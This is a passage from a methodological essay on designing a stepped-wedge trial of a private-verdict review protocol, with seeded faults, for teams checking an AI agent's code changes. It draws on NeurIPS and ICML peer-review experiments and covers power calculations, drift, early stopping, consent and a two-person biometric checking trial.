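Scientific conferences have run much larger experiments on group review, though the papers were written by people. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at least three reviewers and an area chair assess each paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which the organizers sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on about 26% of them.

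*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so the kappa is only about 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These figures slightly overstate agreement because they count as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

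The two committees disagreed on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous, so a team's unanimity is weak evidence that another team would decide the same way. The committees were even less consistent in flagging problems than in judging quality. One flagged 23 papers for possible ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Nobody knew which papers deserved acceptance, so the experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how interesting a paper is, whereas the presence of a seeded fault is a matter of fact. The 2021 organizers also formed a new pair of committees for each paper, so the results don't provide an ICC for teams that stay together.

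### Does the first speaker sway the group?

Private verdicts are meant to stop the first speaker from swaying everybody else. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, looked for this influence at ICML, another machine-learning conference. They chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had received differing scores. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the rest. They then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that similar people would take part in both groups.

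The requests changed who spoke first. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. Yet the conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher for the first group, so a positive opener can't have helped papers much on average.

The first speaker's small influence in the ICML trial doesn't count against private verdicts. Reviewers in both groups had written their reviews before the discussion, which may be why the influence was so small. Stelmakh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the first proposal strongly predicted the group's decision, but in two of these no one had assigned the first speaker, so those who spoke first may have been more assertive. The company's trial would compare teams that commit to a view before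 talking with teams that don't, which the ICML trial could not do.

### A stepped-wedge trial with 24 teams

Suppose the company has 24 review teams, and managers have decided that all of them will adopt private verdicts within a year. The trial has five periods of two months each. Every team uses the old protocol in the first period, and six teams switch at the start of each later period. Each team reviews 25 seeded faults per period.

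The researchers group the teams into six blocks of four with similar past catch rates, then randomly give each team in a block a different switching date. This spreads strong and weak teams evenly across the dates. There are 191 million possible schedules, so a permutation test can produce a very small p-value. That was impossible in the Norwegian checklist trial, which had only five specialties.

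Baio, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial*, set out the standard formula, which Hussey and Hughes published in 2007. It gives the variance of the estimated effect:

variance = I × s² × (s² + J × t²) ÷ [(I × U − W) × s² + (U² + I × J × U − J × W − I × V) × t²]

For a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70% and an ICC of 0.05, the values are:

- I is the number of teams (24) and J is the number of periods (5).
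- s² is the chance variance of one team's catch rate in one period. Midway between the two catch rates, a single decision has a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Chance accounts for 95% of this, and averaging 25 decisions gives 0.95 × 0.2275 ÷ 25 = 0.00865.
- t² is the variance between teams, 0.05 × 0.2275 = 0.01138.
- U counts each period that each team spends on the new protocol, 6 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 60.
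- W squares the number of teams on the new protocol in each period and adds the results, 6² + 12² + 18² + 24² = 1,080.
- V squares the number of periods that each team spends on the new protocol and adds the results, 6 × (4² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 180.

The variance is 0.00088, so the standard error is about 3.0 percentage points. The trial then has 92% power to detect a 10-point effect, or about 90% with the stricter significance threshold that 24 teams require.

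If the company instead ran a parallel trial, with 12 teams assigned to each protocol for all five periods, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the power only 57%. The stepped wedge does better because it compares each team with itself, which matters even more if teams differ a lot. With an ICC of 0.2, the parallel trial's power falls to 20%, while the stepped wedge has 94%.

Baio and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore general trends over time will greatly overestimate a stepped-wedge trial's power. They cite a review of 38 such trials, ten of which had used sample-size formulas meant for other designs.

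### If teams get better or worse during the trial

The Hussey and Hughes formula assumes that a team's performance changes over time only through trends that all teams share. But a team may lose its best reviewer or take on unfamiliar work, which makes its past results a poorer guide to its present ones. The cluster autocorrelation measures this drift. In the simplest model, it is the correlation between a team's underlying catch rates in two different periods, so a value of 1 means no drift.

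Girling and Hemming (2016), in *Statistical efficiency and optimal design for stepped cluster studies*, give a formula that allows for drift. With the same 24 teams, seeded faults and ICC of 0.05, it gives these chances of detecting a 10-point effect:

| Cluster autocorrelation | Stepped wedge | Parallel trial | Parallel trial with first period as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no drift) | 92% | 57% | 83% |
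| 0.8 | 86% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% | 80% |

Drift makes it less useful to compare a team with its own past. It helps the ordinary parallel trial, because a team's good and bad periods partly cancel out over ten months. Drift reduces the stepped wedge's power more when teams differ more. With an ICC of 0.2 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, that power falls from 94% to 67%.

In *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues (2026) estimated autocorrelations of 0.83 to 1.00 for hospital deaths among intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand. Review teams may well change more over time, since replacing one person changes a quarter of a four-person team.

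The last column of the table describes a trial in which all 24 teams use the old protocol in the first period, and a random half then switch together. This trial is almost as powerful as the stepped wedge, and it still has a comparison group in the final period. The company should prefer it if managers will let half the teams wait ten months. The stepped wedge is better only if every team has to switch during the trial.

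### If the AI agent improves on a switching date

If an upgrade makes faults harder to catch by the same amount under both protocols, it does little harm, because the analysis estimates the overall detection rate separately for each period. But the result becomes misleading if the upgrade changes how much private verdicts help.

Suppose private verdicts add 10 points with the old agent, and nothing once the company upgrades the agent at the start of period 4. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, derive how much each period counts towards the estimate when the analysis assumes a constant effect:

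| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams using private verdicts | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| True benefit in points | none yet | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the estimate | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The expected estimate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7 points. The company would report a substantial benefit from a protocol that no longer helps with its current agent. The last period has no weight because no team is still on the old protocol, so if the upgrade came at the start of period 5, the estimate would stay at 10 points.

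An analysis that allows the effect to grow with practice, as Kenny and colleagues suggest for other reasons, can make this problem worse. Lee and colleagues simulated a ten-period trial in which the benefit faded by calendar date and averaged 1.3 units. An analysis that assumed the effect depended on how long each group had used the treatment estimated a negative average effect. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) makes the same assumption, and lists a major outside shock in the middle of a trial as a case where the assumption would fail.

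The best protection is still to have one version of the agent write all the test changes in advance. The company must also avoid giving each team the upgraded agent on the day it switches protocols, because no analysis could then separate the effect of the upgrade from the effect of the protocol. In the parallel trial, the company can compare 12 teams with 12 others in every period after the first, so it can at least see if a benefit disappears halfway through.

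### What the researchers record

The main outcome is the share of seeded faults that a team blocks for the right reason. The researchers should analyse each team according to its assigned switching date and set a limit on false alarms in advance, such as a rise of no more than 5 points.

The researchers prepare 75 changes for each period, each in a faulty and a clean version. For each change, a random third of the teams on each protocol receive the faulty version and the rest receive the clean one, so each team sees 25 faulty and 50 clean changes. If the false alarm rate stays at about 20%, the trial has roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 5 percentage points.

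The fidelity log contains verdict times and meeting recordings from both protocols. In a stepped wedge, every team knows that it will eventually switch, so some may switch early, and the log shows how many did. To assess implementation, the company records minutes per change, how often four reviewers are available, reviewers' ratings of the protocol after three months, and requests to leave the work. It continues these measurements after the trial, although by then a stepped wedge has no comparison teams.

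If each of a team's four reviewers spends ten minutes on each test change, 75 changes take the team 50 hours of labour per period. For 24 teams over five periods, that is 6,000 hours, or about 4% of the reviewers' working time.

In *The relative efficiency of staircase and stepped wedge cluster randomised trial designs*, Grantham, Forbes and colleagues (2025) describe a basic staircase design that measures each group only in the period before its switch and the period after. With this design, the company would need 2,400 hours instead of 6,000, but power would fall from 92% to about 78% under the assumptions of the first calculation, with no drift.

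### When to stop early

Someone outside the company's management should examine the results once, after the third period, when half of the teams have switched. The standard error would then be about 3.8 points. A reasonable rule is to stop the trial if the catch rate is more than about 7 points lower with private verdicts. If the protocol is harmless, this rule would stop the trial only about 2.5% of the time.

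Researchers shouldn't end the trial early just because the protocol seems to work. If they tested the result at the 5% level after each of the last four periods, the chance of a false positive would rise to roughly 13%. Stopping early would also remove the comparison teams, which researchers need to learn whether the benefit lasts. If a planted fault reaches a released product, the company should immediately suspend planting faults.

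### Consent and monitoring

An employer can usually introduce a new review procedure without asking each employee to agree. But planting faults and recording meetings for research raises further questions, especially if employees fear losing their jobs over a missed fault.

In the conference experiments, neither the 2021 NeurIPS committees nor the ICML reviewers knew about the experiment they were in. An ethics board approved the NeurIPS experiment, and the organizers warned authors in the call for papers, in general terms, that they would run randomized experiments. This secrecy is easier to defend for volunteers who assess other people's papers than for employees whose employer is observing them.

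The company should warn reviewers about planted faults and tell them what it will record and store. It should seek approval from an independent ethics board and consult staff representatives. Only the researchers should see individual results, and the company should promise in writing not to use them to decide pay, promotion or dismissal. It should delete the recordings after coding them.

Because a team shares one decision, a member's refusal to take part complicates the use of the whole team's data. Researchers can leave that data out, but they should settle this before random assignment. Otherwise, teams that dislike the new protocol may withdraw after learning when they have to switch, which would bias the comparison between the remaining teams. If refusals are settled beforehand, the result will apply to teams willing to take part.

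NeurIPS also protected authors from bad luck by accepting a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it and nobody found a fatal flaw. This rule added 92 papers to the 2021 conference. The company could similarly avoid penalizing teams for the trial's extra work by excluding planted changes from their deadlines and performance targets.

### Keeping planted faults out of released work

A release system that blocks every change on a list of planted faults can fail, so the company needs a second barrier. It can put the planted changes in a separate copy of the code that looks normal in the review tool but has no route to the released product. Before the trial, the keeper of the list should submit some harmless test changes, let reviewers approve them, and check that none reaches the released product.

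Planted faults can also spread indirectly. Another developer might build on a planted change, so the keeper should withdraw it as soon as the team has decided. The AI agent might read the faulty code and repeat the mistake in real work, so it should have no access to the copy. The company should also exclude planted changes and teams' verdicts on them from the agent's training data. After each period, someone should search the released code for every fault on the list.

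Auditors may also find real faults. They should report serious ones immediately, whichever protocol the team uses. The researchers should first record the team's original decision, so that they don't count the correction as a catch.

### Should two reviewers work separately or confer?

A smaller trial could compare separate and joint checking, a question raised by the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches. Pairs of trained checkers would decide whether two photographs show the same person. In one arm, the partners would work in different rooms, and a match would count only if both confirmed it. In the other, they would look at the photographs together, talk, and give a joint answer. Both arms would have the same time for each case.

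Suppose one person alone confirms 20% of false matches and 90% of genuine ones. If two such people make errors independently, both will confirm 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2) but only 81% of genuine ones (0.9 × 0.9). If the two confer and one dominates, the rates may stay at 20% and 90%. The trial therefore has to measure both how often pairs confirm false matches and how often they fail to confirm genuine ones.

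Agreement between partners would be a poor outcome measure. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of medical care reviewers by Hofer and colleagues (2000), in which discussing the quality of care made partners agree more with each other but not with reviewers in other pairs. The partners may have settled on a shared answer rather than the right one.

Partners make some of the same mistakes, so working separately will probably help less than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose pairs who work separately confirm 10% of false matches and pairs who confer confirm 20%. If each pair judges 30 false and 30 genuine matches and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.05, the trial needs about 17 pairs per arm, or 68 people in total. Both arms should use the same sets of photographs, drawn from a larger collection.

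A third arm, in which the second checker sees the first one's answer but can't discuss it, would need another 17 pairs. It would test an arrangement that the AI Act doesn't clearly allow or forbid.
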